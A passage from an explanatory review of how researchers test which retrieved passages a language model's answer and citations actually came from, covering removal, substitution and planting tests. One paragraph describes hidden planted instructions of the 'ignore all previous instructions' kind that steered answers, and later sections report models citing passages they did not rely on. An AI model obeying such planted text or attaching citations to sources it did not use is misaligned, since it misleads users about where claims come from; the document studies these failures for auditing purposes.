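The method uses the logit because a linear model can predict values outside the 0-to-1 range of probabilities. The linear model is sparse because LASSO, the fitting procedure, penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this by counting the relevant sources, which are usually few even in long contexts. Sparsity reduces the number of deletions the method needs. In one of their examples, the context has 98 sentences, so leave-one-out would take 98 deletions, but ContextCite fitted an accurate model from 32.

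ContextCite would credit both passages in the A and B example, because about half of the subsets that contain A don't contain B. Fitting a linear model to all four combinations gives each passage a weight of about 2.6 on the logit scale. But this model predicts a probability of 0.97 with both passages, 0.68 with one and 0.13 with neither, while the actual values are 0.90, 0.86 and 0.05. A linear model assumes that the effect of removing two sources is the sum of the effects of removing each. That was close to true in the 98-sentence example, where two sentences accounted for most of the response, but it is false whenever sources duplicate or depend on each other.

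Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a whole Wikipedia article, questions that need several documents, and summaries of news articles. They used two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat four other methods: leave-one-out, the model's average attention to each source, a gradient-based score, and the similarity between source and statement. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so it isn't a dependable substitute.

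An experiment with planted instructions gives better evidence that the scores track real causes. The researchers hid text in the context that told the model what to answer, in the style of "ignore all previous instructions". ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. When an attack like this succeeds, the cause of the answer is known, which is rare in this field. It is also an easy case, since no other source would have produced the same output.

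The method can also help with checking facts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the top-scoring sources for its own answer and asked whether they supported it. The model's judgments predicted which answers were right substantially better when it saw only these sources than when it saw the whole context. This check considers both which sources influenced the answer and whether they support it. A statement deserves suspicion if its most influential sources don't support it, regardless of its citation.

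### The two standard checks of an attribution method

Two checks from the ContextCite paper have become standard for comparing attribution methods. The top-*k* log-probability drop deletes the *k* highest-scoring sources together and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. A bigger drop means the method found more important sources. The linear datamodeling score instead deletes many random sets of sources. For each set, it adds up the scores of the remaining sources to predict how probable the answer will be. It then computes the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities, where 1 means the method put every set in the right order.

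Both have quirks, which show up when we add a passage C to the example. C has no information about the village, but deleting it always lowers the log-probability by 0.08, perhaps because the prompt gets shorter. Leave-one-out now ranks C first, with 0.08 against 0.05 for A and B, while Shapley values put A and B far ahead, at 1.45 each. Leave-one-out scores better on the top-1 drop, because deleting C lowers the log-probability more than deleting A. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that no method can beat leave-one-out when *k* is 1, since it picks the source whose removal causes the largest drop. Shapley values score better on the top-2 drop, because they would delete A and B, for a drop of 2.9, while leave-one-out would delete C and A, for a drop of 0.13.

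The linear datamodeling score barely reflects the problem. Leave-one-out gets a rank correlation of about 0.93 across all eight combinations of the three passages, even though it ranks an irrelevant passage first and understates A and B by a factor of 29. The metric depends on how well a method orders the combinations, so a high value doesn't mean the scores for individual passages are meaningful.

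*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* raises a more basic objection, which is that both checks are themselves removal tests. They measure how well a method predicts the effect of deleting text, so a method can do well on them and still give a near-zero score to a passage whose content the model also knows. The objection is serious for anyone tracing where an existing answer came from, because the model may have used that passage and neither the score nor the checks would show it.

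### Cheaper tests and longer contexts

Some developers use removal scores as a reward when they train models to cite, and auditors may want to test thousands of answers. Both need scores that take little compute. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes tricks for approximating leave-one-out scores for large models, and these tricks can be combined.

A language model processes its prompt from left to right, so when the auditor deletes passage 7, everything the model computed for passages 1 to 6 is still valid. Storing and reusing those results saves about half the computation and, apart from rounding, doesn't change the scores.

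Another way to speed this up is to delete large pieces before small ones. To score the sentences in a ten-paragraph document, AttriBoT might delete each paragraph in turn, keep the two that mattered most, and then test sentences only within those. If each paragraph has ten sentences, the formula in the paper gives a speedup of nearly eight. This assumes that deleting a paragraph has about the same effect as the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences. On Hotpot QA (the dataset of questions that need several documents), the correlation between the two was 0.97. That is an average, and the assumption won't hold for a claim like the one about the village. If A and B are in different paragraphs, deleting either paragraph changes little, and AttriBoT may drop both before it tests any sentences.

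Using a smaller model of the same family reduces computation the most. The large model writes the answer, and the small one scores it with passages deleted. Scoring with an 8-billion-parameter model instead of a 70-billion one reduces the computation nearly ninefold. The two models' scores correlated highly on Hotpot QA, but an auditor should be careful with well-known facts, because a small model has presumably memorized less and may need a passage that the large model could do without. AttriBoT can also use the small model only to discard unpromising passages, then score the rest with the large one. In the Hotpot QA tests, the small models kept 90% of the important sources when they discarded half of the context.

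Together these tricks made scoring more than 300 times faster in some cases, and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. The evaluation measured accuracy by how well the fast method recovered the sources that stood out in the large model's own leave-one-out scores, so AttriBoT inherits any flaws in those scores.

TracLLM, a 2025 tool, traces answers back through long contexts. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes it as combining leave-one-out-style scores with an informed search, which uses the results so far to decide where to look next and can skip most of the text. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) write in *Tokengeist* that it also removes noise from the scores.

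*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compared attribution tools on Llama-3-8B, combining necessity and sufficiency into one score between 0 and 1. The results suggest that no tool is reliably best. When each tool could pick only one passage, TracLLM scored 0.61, ContextCite 0.38 and AttriBoT 0.31. With three passages, ContextCite scored 0.56, TracLLM 0.53 and AttriBoT 0.43. The underlying values for these tools mostly change in steps of an eighth, which suggests that the differences may be due to a few questions or to rounding.

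Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, aim to score individual tokens. Exact testing takes one run per token, so a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,000 runs. They show that under one assumption the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the length of the prompt.

Their method gradually reduces the model's attention to each token instead of deleting the token. Each token gets a weight between 0, where it is fully present, and 1, where the model can no longer attend to it. A Taylor expansion approximates the model's output as a function of these weights, with a linear term, a quadratic term and so on. One backward pass through the network gives the linear term for every token. The method estimates the higher-order terms by probing the model in random directions and averaging the results. For the tokens whose estimates look least certain, it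 computes the effect of removal exactly.

The assumption, called stability, requires that the coefficients of the *r*-th term have a total size of at most α(B)/B^*r* for every B > 0, where α(B) doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The higher terms then shrink quickly, so a handful of terms are enough. For an error of about ε, the number of runs is proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better. For ε = 0.01 the expression is about 215, but the actual number of runs also depends on an unspecified constant. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it also computes derivatives.

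It is unknown whether commercial models are stable in this sense. Liaw and colleagues found that the coefficients in Llama-3.2-1B decay as the assumption requires, but that model is very small, and they tested the method on a small retrieval task. They also warn that there is no agreed way to turn a token down and that some ways won't satisfy the assumption. Even a perfect estimate would be a leave-one-out score, so the method would be much faster but would still give A and B 0.05 each.

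### Do removal scores find the right passages?

A faster removal score is useful only if removal scores pick out the right passages. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu and colleagues tested this with prompts they built. Each prompt contained two passages that gave different correct answers to a question with several answers, plus padding passages, for a total of up to 24. They checked whether each method ranked the two answer passages above the padding. They report the result as AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive case (here, an answer passage) above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

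With 24 passages and padding from unrelated questions, two simple similarity measures scored close to 1.0, while leave-one-out scored 0.829. One was BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, and the other compared the meanings of question and passage. This test is easy for similarity measures because the padding is about something else. The researchers then used padding that was retrieved for the same question but contained none of its answers. With three passages in the prompt, BM25 fell to 0.444 and the comparison of meanings to 0.484, no better than guessing. Leave-one-out scored 0.876 with three passages and 0.824 with 24.

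This is the paper's most useful result for an auditor, because real retrieval systems return passages that are all on topic. Estimating which source a model used by finding the most similar one therefore mostly measures what the search engine already selected. A high score for an attribution method also means little until you know which other passages it had to distinguish from the right ones.

The paper describes its setup as "absolute causal ground truth", which is too strong. The researchers knew which passages contained the answers, but not which ones the model used. If the model remembered an answer and ignored the passage containing it, a correct removal score would be low, and the test would count it as an error. An AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88 therefore reflects both the method's mistakes and cases where the model didn't need the passage. With an AUROC in that range, a single low score is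 also weak evidence that the model didn't use a passage.

A harder version of the test used padding that repeated the same answers, a case where leave-one-out should struggle, judging by the A and B example. It measured the share of the intended answers that the top-ranked passages covered together. Leave-one-out covered 0.792, which was 0.144 better than a random ranking. Replacing passages with neutral text was 0.134 better than random, ContextCite was slightly worse at 0.105 better, and BM25 was no better than random. Leave-one-out did better than the example suggests, probably because the test depends only on the order of the scores. A relevant passage that scores 0.05 still ranks above irrelevant ones that score 0.01. But an improvement from about 0.65 to 0.79 is modest for a method that the paper calls "indispensable".

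Liu and colleagues also compared their scores with a language model's judgments of which documents an answer drew on, over 858 documents. In the text they call the agreement decisive, but according to the figure caption, a simple similarity measure matched the judge's overall pattern equally well, and the removal score was better only at picking out the main source.

### Scores in wider prompts

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues report a "dilution law": as the number of passages in a prompt grows, the model uses a smaller share of them. They count a passage as used if its score, normalized within the prompt, passes a cutoff. The share of used passages has an elasticity of −0.68 with respect to the number of passages, so doubling the number cuts the share by about 38%. They treat this as a built-in limit on the model's attention.

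The numbers support a milder conclusion. In ordinary search results, after filtering out passages that repeated each other, the share of passages used fell from 57.5% with two passages to 16.4% with 24, but the number used rose from about 1.2 to 3.9. A model that always needed and used exactly two passages would have an elasticity of −1, a steeper fall than any of the paper's estimates, which range from −0.43 to −0.68. Part of the decline also comes from normalization, which divides a fixed total among the passages in a prompt. The paper also shows that the estimate depends on the type of cutoff and on whether the answer is preset.

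Whatever the cause, Liu and colleagues' cutoff for freely written answers drops from about 0.36 with two passages to 0.07 with 24, so a threshold tuned on short prompts will miss most of the used passages in long ones. Two systems that retrieve different numbers of passages can't share a threshold, and their average scores aren't comparable. An auditor can calibrate for a given prompt size by adding passages from unrelated questions and measuring their scores.

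### Agents, where a source acts through earlier turns

Removal and most other attribution methods treat everything before the answer as one flat text. This works poorly for agents, which call tools, summarize the results and act on their own summaries several turns later. Once an agent has copied a figure from a web page into its notes, deleting the page barely changes its final answer, because the notes still contain the figure. The page and the notes are substitutes, like passages A and B, except that the notes got the figure from the page.

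Tang and colleagues give an example from airline customer support. In turn 28, an agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent had worked this out in turn 24 from a health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance field that a tool returned in turn 9. That lookup depended on a user ID from turn 3. A flat attribution method gives its highest score to turn 27, where a tool confirms that the booking was canceled. That turn contains nothing about insurance, so someone checking it couldn't confirm or refute the agent's claim. Tang and colleagues call this failure "provenance collapse".

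Their system, Tokengeist, applies an attribution method repeatedly, working backwards:

1. Score all the earlier turns for their influence on the claim, and keep the top three.
2. If a selected turn came from the user or the system prompt, stop there, because it is an original source.
3. If it is a tool result, move to the turn in which the agent called the tool, since the model didn't write the result.
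4. If the agent wrote it, treat that whole turn as the new text to explain, and start again.

This continues for up to eight levels and produces a graph of which turns contributed to which. Tokengeist then prunes links that are much weaker than the strongest one at the same point. Any attribution method can supply the scores. Tang and colleagues tried five, including ContextCite, and methods based on the model's attention gave the strongest results.

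To test it, they built a benchmark of 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, most of them about airline or retail support, with a reference graph for each claim. Across four open models, flat attribution found between 11% and 38% of the original sources, and Tokengeist found between 82% and 94%. Using an attribution method recursively beat using it once for every method, model and dataset they tried. Because the scoring method is the same on both sides, that comparison is convincing evidence that going backwards step by step helps.

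It is less clear whether the graphs show what the agent relied on. Language models wrote the reference graphs, and people reviewed a sample of 100 and settled the 1.1% of cases where the models disagreed badly. Both the models and the people worked from the transcript, so a reference graph records where the information appears, not what caused the agent to write the claim. In the larger part of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations and a different, open model did the attribution. The scores there describe what the open model would attend to when reading the transcript, though Tang and colleagues present this setup as an advantage because it lets them trace agents whose internals are private. If GPT-4.1 had learned the airline's refund rules in training, this setup would not reveal it.

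To confirm a link, an auditor has to intervene on the agent itself. The auditor can remove the insurance field from turn 9, let the agent continue, and see whether it still promises a refund. Tokengeist can help the auditor choose which of dozens of turns to test. The reruns are resource-intensive and hard to compare, since an agent that doesn't find the field may call another tool or ask the customer, then make the same promise for a different reason.

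## Changing a fact in the passages to see whether the answer follows

Removal tests reveal little about a fact that the model also remembers. The substitution test avoids this problem by changing the fact in the passages so that it conflicts with what the model remembers.

Abbas and colleagues ran the test on years and other numbers, in five steps:

1. Ask the question with the retrieved passages and save the answer.
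2. Find a number that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. Replace it with a false number everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. Ask the question again with the edited passages.
5. Label the claim contextual if the new answer gives the false number, and parametric (from memory) if it gives the original one. If it gives neither, the case is undetermined.

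One of their questions asks when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The edit changed the starting year in the passages from 1037 to 1866. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, still gave 1037 as the starting year and cited passages 1 and 2. The other answers in this table are invented to show how the test would label them.

| Answer after the edit | Label |
|---|---|
| It began in 1037 [1][2]. (The real answer) | From memory |
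| It began in 1866 [1][2]. | From the passages |
| It began in the Middle Ages [1]. | Undetermined, since neither number appears |
| Sources give both 1037 and 1866 [1][2]. | Undetermined, since both appear and the model doesn't object to either |
| The passages say 1866, but I believe it was 1037, so they may contain an error [1]. | Conflict-flagged, which Abbas and colleagues count as from the passages |

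The markers in the real answer point to passages that now read 1866, so the citation, which was correct in the original run, is wrong in the edited one.

The label covers only the number, and the rest of the sentence may have a different source. Another question was who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edit changed the film's year from 1977 to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977, so the claim counts as coming from memory. However, the model may have taken the actor's name, which answers the question, from the passages it cited.

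### The origin of the test

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the method under the name entity substitution. In their example, the question asks whom the US fought in World War I. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" throughout the passage, and the model still answered "Germany". They summarized the results as a memorization ratio:

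M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute. The rates Abbas and colleagues report are the same ratio, computed for numbers in cited answers.

Longpre and colleagues trained their models to answer questions from passages, so "memory" there partly meant answers learned in that training. For questions that were in the training data, or whose answers were, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The models also kept the original answer more often when it was a date or a number than when it was a person, place or organization. That comparison used nonsensical substitutes, such as a date in place of a country. If the pattern also holds for sensible substitutes, a test that edits only numbers will overstate how often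 other kinds of fact come from memory.

Training can also affect whether a model's answer follows the changed passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model trained to read several passages per question, and its memorization ratio was below 3.6% on one dataset and 8.5% on another.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) explains that a low ratio can mean either that the model prefers the passages or that it never knew the original answer. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, but the model had the passage when it answered, so a correct answer didn't show that it knew the fact. To separate the two explanations, an auditor has to ask the question without any passages.

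### How often claims came from memory

Abbas and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5 on 800 questions each from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with long answers. Each prompt had five passages and two worked examples of cited answers. The models always chose the most probable next token, so differences between runs can't come from random sampling. Depending on the model, between 542 and 613 of the 800 answers contained a number that the researchers could edit.

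| Model | Parameters (billions) | From memory / all labelled claims | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 6 / 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 27 / 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 38 / 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 35 / 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 | 56 / 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 70 / 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

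The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, but mostly at the two ends of the range. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models have indistinguishable rates. Llama's rate is nearly double that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so an auditor can't estimate a system's rate from its parameter count.

Larger models presumably answer from memory more often because they remember more. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions without passages, it gave the true value for 220 claims but not for the other 205. When given the edited passages, it answered from memory on 13.2% of the first group and 2.9% of the second. It still followed the passages on 191 of the 220 claims whose true value it could recall.

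The rate also rose with the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 5.4% with none to 8.2% with two and 12.6% with four. Abbas and colleagues suggest that a model that cites more readily has more citable claims to get wrong. That would explain a larger number of memory claims but not a larger share, so the cause is still unclear. The number of passages made no detectable difference, and the rate stayed between 7.7% and 9.3% with one, three, five and ten passages.

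Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 4.5% on ELI5, a dataset that asks for long explanations, and 2.4% on QAMPARI, which asks for lists. These figures come from only four and three memory claims, respectively, which is too few for a comparison with ASQA.

### When the old value is still in the prompt

In the first version of their test, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of each passage but left its title alone. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give 2029 as the year of the Games. If a model answered "2016" because it had read the title, it had used the passage, but its claim was counted as coming from memory.

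The researchers found the mistake by having people check the labels. Annotators who couldn't see the automatic labels disagreed with 18 of 97, and 15 of those disagreements came from this mistake. The researchers later found that between 31% and 95% of the claims first labelled as memory still had the true value visible in a title or in the question.

On ASQA, the correction lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI, the error had raised the rate almost sevenfold, from 2.4% to 16.2%, although the paper describes it as roughly doubling the rates. The uncorrected rates were all between 12% and 22%, which the researchers at first took to be a stable finding across datasets. Other substitution studies could contain the same error, so an auditor who wants to use their rates should check whether each study edited every occurrence of the value.

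Editing every copy of the value may still not be enough. Suppose a passage says that Tughril Beg founded the Seljuk Empire in 1037 and ruled for 26 years, until 1063. If the edit changes only 1037, the model can subtract 26 from 1063 and get the original date from the passage. The test would again label the claim as coming from memory.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, show how much work it takes to prevent this. They turned 100 Wikipedia introductions into templates and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Each template has rules for the replacements: events must stay in order, parts must still add up to their total, and a person can't live to 800. A language model drafted the rules and questions, and 15 people spent an estimated 200 hours in total reviewing them. Almost half of the drafted questions and answers needed correction. An auditor with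 a few dozen claims can prevent the problem by reading each edited passage for anything that gives the old value away.

### Claims the test can't label, and labels in doubt

This test only covers claims that share a number with the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers had such a number, but only 16.5% of the ELI5 answers and 21.8% of the QAMPARI answers did. Medical or legal advice often has no number to edit, so the measured rates may not apply to it.

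Between 19% and 24% of the records with an editable number were undetermined, because the new answer gave neither the original number nor the edited one. For Qwen2.5-14B, that is about 125 of 545 records. The reported rate of answers from memory, 13.3%, excludes these records. If none of them came from memory, the rate over all 545 would be about 10%, and if all of them did, it would be about 33%.

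Memory may still play a part in undetermined answers. Tighidet and colleagues found that all nine models they tested reasoned less accurately about the invented documents than about the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. But when the models got a reasoning question wrong, they gave the answer from the real document only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Familiarity with a subject seems to help a model read about it, and a test that looks for the old value in the answer will miss that effect. The rate was low partly because the questions also used invented names, which gave the models little to recognize.

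Some answers change just because a passage's wording changed, even though its facts did not. Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers in the passages with synonyms, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". At least 15% of the time, their model gave an answer that was neither the original nor the synonym. Auditors can make similar edits to a few of their own passages and count the undetermined cases.

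**Answers that object to the edit.** In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the true and the planted value and objected to the source. Llama did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the planted year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed too high and might be an error.

The choice of how to count these answers affects the result more than anything else in the study. Abbas and colleagues count them as contextual, which gives the 13.3% in the table. Leaving them out raises the figure to 20.0%, and counting them as memory would raise it to 47% (196 of 420 claims).

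The researchers call these answers contextual because they report the passages' value. This is fair for the *Jersey Shore* answer, but the rule only checks that the answer contains both values and an objection. An answer that mentions 1866 to correct it to 1037 would get the same label. The researchers also wrote their list of objecting phrases after reading this model's answers, so it may miss objections that other models word differently.

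After the titles were fixed, three graduate students judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, half labelled contextual and half parametric. They saw the question, the edited passages and the answer, but not the label. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66. The students agreed with each other slightly less than their majority agreed with the labels.

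In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the students attributed the claim to memory and the test attributed it to the passages. Fifteen of those 18 answers followed the passage while objecting to it. Abbas and colleagues think people read a plainly false answer as the model's own error even when it repeats the passage. The students may also have been partly right, since a model can't object to a date without using what it remembers. But they saw only the transcript, so they couldn't tell where the model got the value. Their agreement with the test shows only that string matching usually identifies which value the answer gives.

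### Rejecting a false value and ignoring a true one

As in the Berlin example, a model that keeps the true value may have ignored the passages, or it may have read the false value and rejected it.

Abbas and colleagues varied the size of the planted error, and it mattered a lot. It wouldn't have mattered if the models that kept the true value had simply ignored the passages.

| Distance of the false year from the true one | Rate from memory, Qwen2.5-7B | Rate from memory, Qwen2.5-14B | Conflict-flagged answers, Qwen2.5-14B |
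|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% | 43 |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% | 140 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% | 193 |

Part of the default rate therefore comes from models rejecting dates that look wrong, which is good behavior. The researchers accept this and say that the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest distance comes closest to showing where a claim came from, so 4.6% and 8.5% are better estimates for these two models than the headline figures. Even these rates may overstate how often the models ignore the passages, because a model that is sure of 1977 can still reject 1974.

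The Seljuk edit is a poor example by this standard because it moved the date by 829 years. The program shifts numbers between 1600 and 2029 by a set number of years and multiplies all others by some factor. Few claims had this problem or either of the other two string-handling faults the researchers found, and excluding all of those claims only lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 8.2% to 8.0%.

**Larger models and the wording of the prompt.** No one seems to have measured citations this way on the large commercial models, but two studies from 2026 tested how such models respond to false documents. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave six models questions about recent events, each with a passage supporting a false answer. One prompt told the model to give the answer it believed correct if the passage contradicted its knowledge. Another told it to check the passage's reliability and then use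 the passage as the main basis for its answer.

For events before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time with the first prompt and 74.8% with the second. o4-mini did so 33.9% and 87.0% of the time. The questions and passages were identical, so in a substitution test the same model would appear much more reliant on its passages under the second prompt. Under the first prompt, a model that kept the true answer despite the passage was following its instructions. An auditor should therefore run the test with the real system's exact prompt, including any rule about which source takes priority.

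A contextual label doesn't show that the model lacked the answer, either. GPT-5.1 answered 552 questions correctly with the first prompt but gave the planted answer with the second. A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and gave the model's own knowledge priority, and GPT-5.1 then got 546 of them right again. Lai and Huang used a single generated passage per question, and the model that wrote the passages also judged the answers, without human checks. Their results are better evidence of how prompts affect answers than of how often deployed systems would repeat a false source.

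Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether models mention a conflict at all. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, questions that every model could already answer, along with documents arguing for a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice version, about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict, and those responses were much more likely to keep the right answer. This supports the worry about the string rule, since responses from these models that object to a document usually also reject it.

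Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. So an answer that gives 1037 without comment may follow reasoning that considered 1866 and dismissed it. An auditor who can see the reasoning can search it for the false value. Finding it shows that the model read the edited passage, but not finding it doesn't show that the model skipped the passage.

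When Luo and colleagues embedded the documents in realistic writing tasks, the models pointed out nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. This is another reason to prefer small, believable edits. The models also sometimes reported a conflict in documents that supported the correct answer, so an auditor who counts objections also needs to count them for unedited passages, as a comparison.

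**Running the test on commercial systems.** Anyone who controls the text that goes into the prompt can run the substitution test on a commercial model, because the test needs only a second answer. Someone who only has access to a finished search assistant can't run it, because they can't edit the web pages the assistant retrieves. Abbas and colleagues say they left out closed models because their method needs token probabilities, but only the detectors they compared need those.

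With search agents, the auditor can simulate the search results instead. *DeepStress* (2026) simulated results in which every relevant document was false. The agents still answered many Hotpot QA questions correctly, apparently from memory, but they depended more on what they retrieved on another benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. The paper concludes that anyone evaluating search agents on Hotpot QA should also run the model without search.

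*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) objects to all tests based on conflict, because they confound where an answer came from with how the model settled a disagreement. The paper instead uses labelled examples in which only one source is available. If the model can recall a name without the passage, the name is removed from the passage, so that a correct answer must come from memory. If it can't, the name is left in, so that a correct answer must come from the passage. This avoids the problem of rejected values, but it leaves out every case in which the passage and memory agree, which is the usual situation when a system cites a source for a well-known fact.

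## Planting the answer's words in another passage to see whether the citation moves

Deleting or altering passages tests where an answer came from, while the planting test examines where the model put the citation. The tester copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite, runs the prompt again and checks whether the citation moves to that passage.

Khan and Bhuyan run it as follows:

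1. Ask the question with the retrieved passages, and have the model end every sentence with exactly one citation. Each sentence with its marker is one claim.
2. Copy a few words of a claim to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for that claim, and change nothing else.
3. Run the same prompt again with the edited passage.
4. Find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original claim, and check whether it cites the edited passage.

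In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5-7B who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that says so. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode called "Christmas with the Joker", mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ran the prompt again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

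From each claim, Khan and Bhuyan plant the four consecutive words with the most characters. This rule is easy to reproduce but somewhat arbitrary. In the Joker sentence, "Ledger plays the Joker" and "Batman The Dark Knight" have as many letters as the words they planted, and either might have given a different result.

### The original study

Wallat and colleagues designed the test to check one of their conditions for a faithful citation, that adding irrelevant text should not change it. They ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, with 1,444 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a dataset of real user questions answerable from Wikipedia. Command R+ marks the words that each citation covers, such as "Emperor penguin", and they planted those words in another passage.

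The researchers planted the answer's words in three kinds of passage. Editing the prompt can change the answer as well as the citation, so they kept only the trials in which the original statement reappeared.

| Passage that received the words | Trials | Old statement reappeared | Model cited the planted passage for it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random passage, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
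| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The old statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of trials. Wallat and colleagues had reported the same rates in their 2024 preprint.

In the abstract of the published version, they write that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". In the conclusion, they write more accurately that up to 57% "of such insertions" result in post-rationalization. The 57% is a share of the trials in which someone had pasted words from a cited statement into a relevant but uncited passage and the model then repeated the statement. It doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, because ordinary prompts contain no pasted text. Even for these experiments, the rate depends on discarding some trials, since 273 is only 39% of all 702.

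The figure is also a share of trials, and one trial can involve several citations. In an example from the random passages, the model named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited passages 1 and 2. Wallat and colleagues then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage alongside 1 and 2. The new citation is wrong, but the original two may have been faithful. Command R+ cites about three passages per statement, so it can cite a planted passage without dropping any of the others. In Khan and Bhuyan's format, the planted passage has to replace the original citation.

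The gap between 12% and 57% is hard to interpret. A passage that the search returned for the same question is already about the right subject, so the planted words may complete a claim that it nearly makes, or it may have supported the claim before the edit. Position could matter too, because the random passages went at the end of the list, and Command R+ cites the first passage more than twice as often as the fifth. Some of that preference is reasonable, since the most relevant passages come first.

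In the published version, Wallat and colleagues added a check on whether the planted passages lacked the claim. For trials in which the model had cited the planted passage, they gave it only that passage and asked the question again. The model produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when given passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most planted passages did not contain the claim.

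This is probably right, but the check is weaker than it looks. For the relevant but uncited passages, the model produced the statement in 57 of 273 cases when given the planted passage, and in 111 when given the original sources. Wallat and colleagues had expected a rate near zero for the planted passage. They didn't report a run with no passages, so some of the 57 may have come from memory. The low rate for the original sources is also a problem, because the model often failed to repeat its own statement even when given the passages it had cited for it.

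Abbas and colleagues compare these rates with the 1.2% to 15.7% they found by substitution and give three reasons for the difference. First, planting detects a citation attached without support, while substitution detects an answer produced without the passages. Second, the top of the Wallat range comes from a condition designed to elicit the behavior. Third, leftover values in passage titles had inflated their own earlier rates. The third reason explains little here, because the planting test doesn't replace any values.

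### The no-planting control

Wallat and colleagues measured how often the model cited the planted passage, but not how often it would have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan added this control and subtract it:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

They tested Qwen2.5-7B on about 500 questions from each of four datasets, with five passages per question. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses web pages. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the model always chose the most probable next token.

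For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the control needed no separate run. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly, so the model gives its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that claim, and the control is zero. If a system samples its output or its search results vary, the auditor has to measure the control.

The test with random passages needed its own baseline, because it replaced an uncited passage with one from another question before planting the answer's words. Without the planted words, the models cited the substituted passage in 17 of 7,625 trials (0.2%).

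| Dataset | Uncited passage retrieved for the question | Passage from another question, after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

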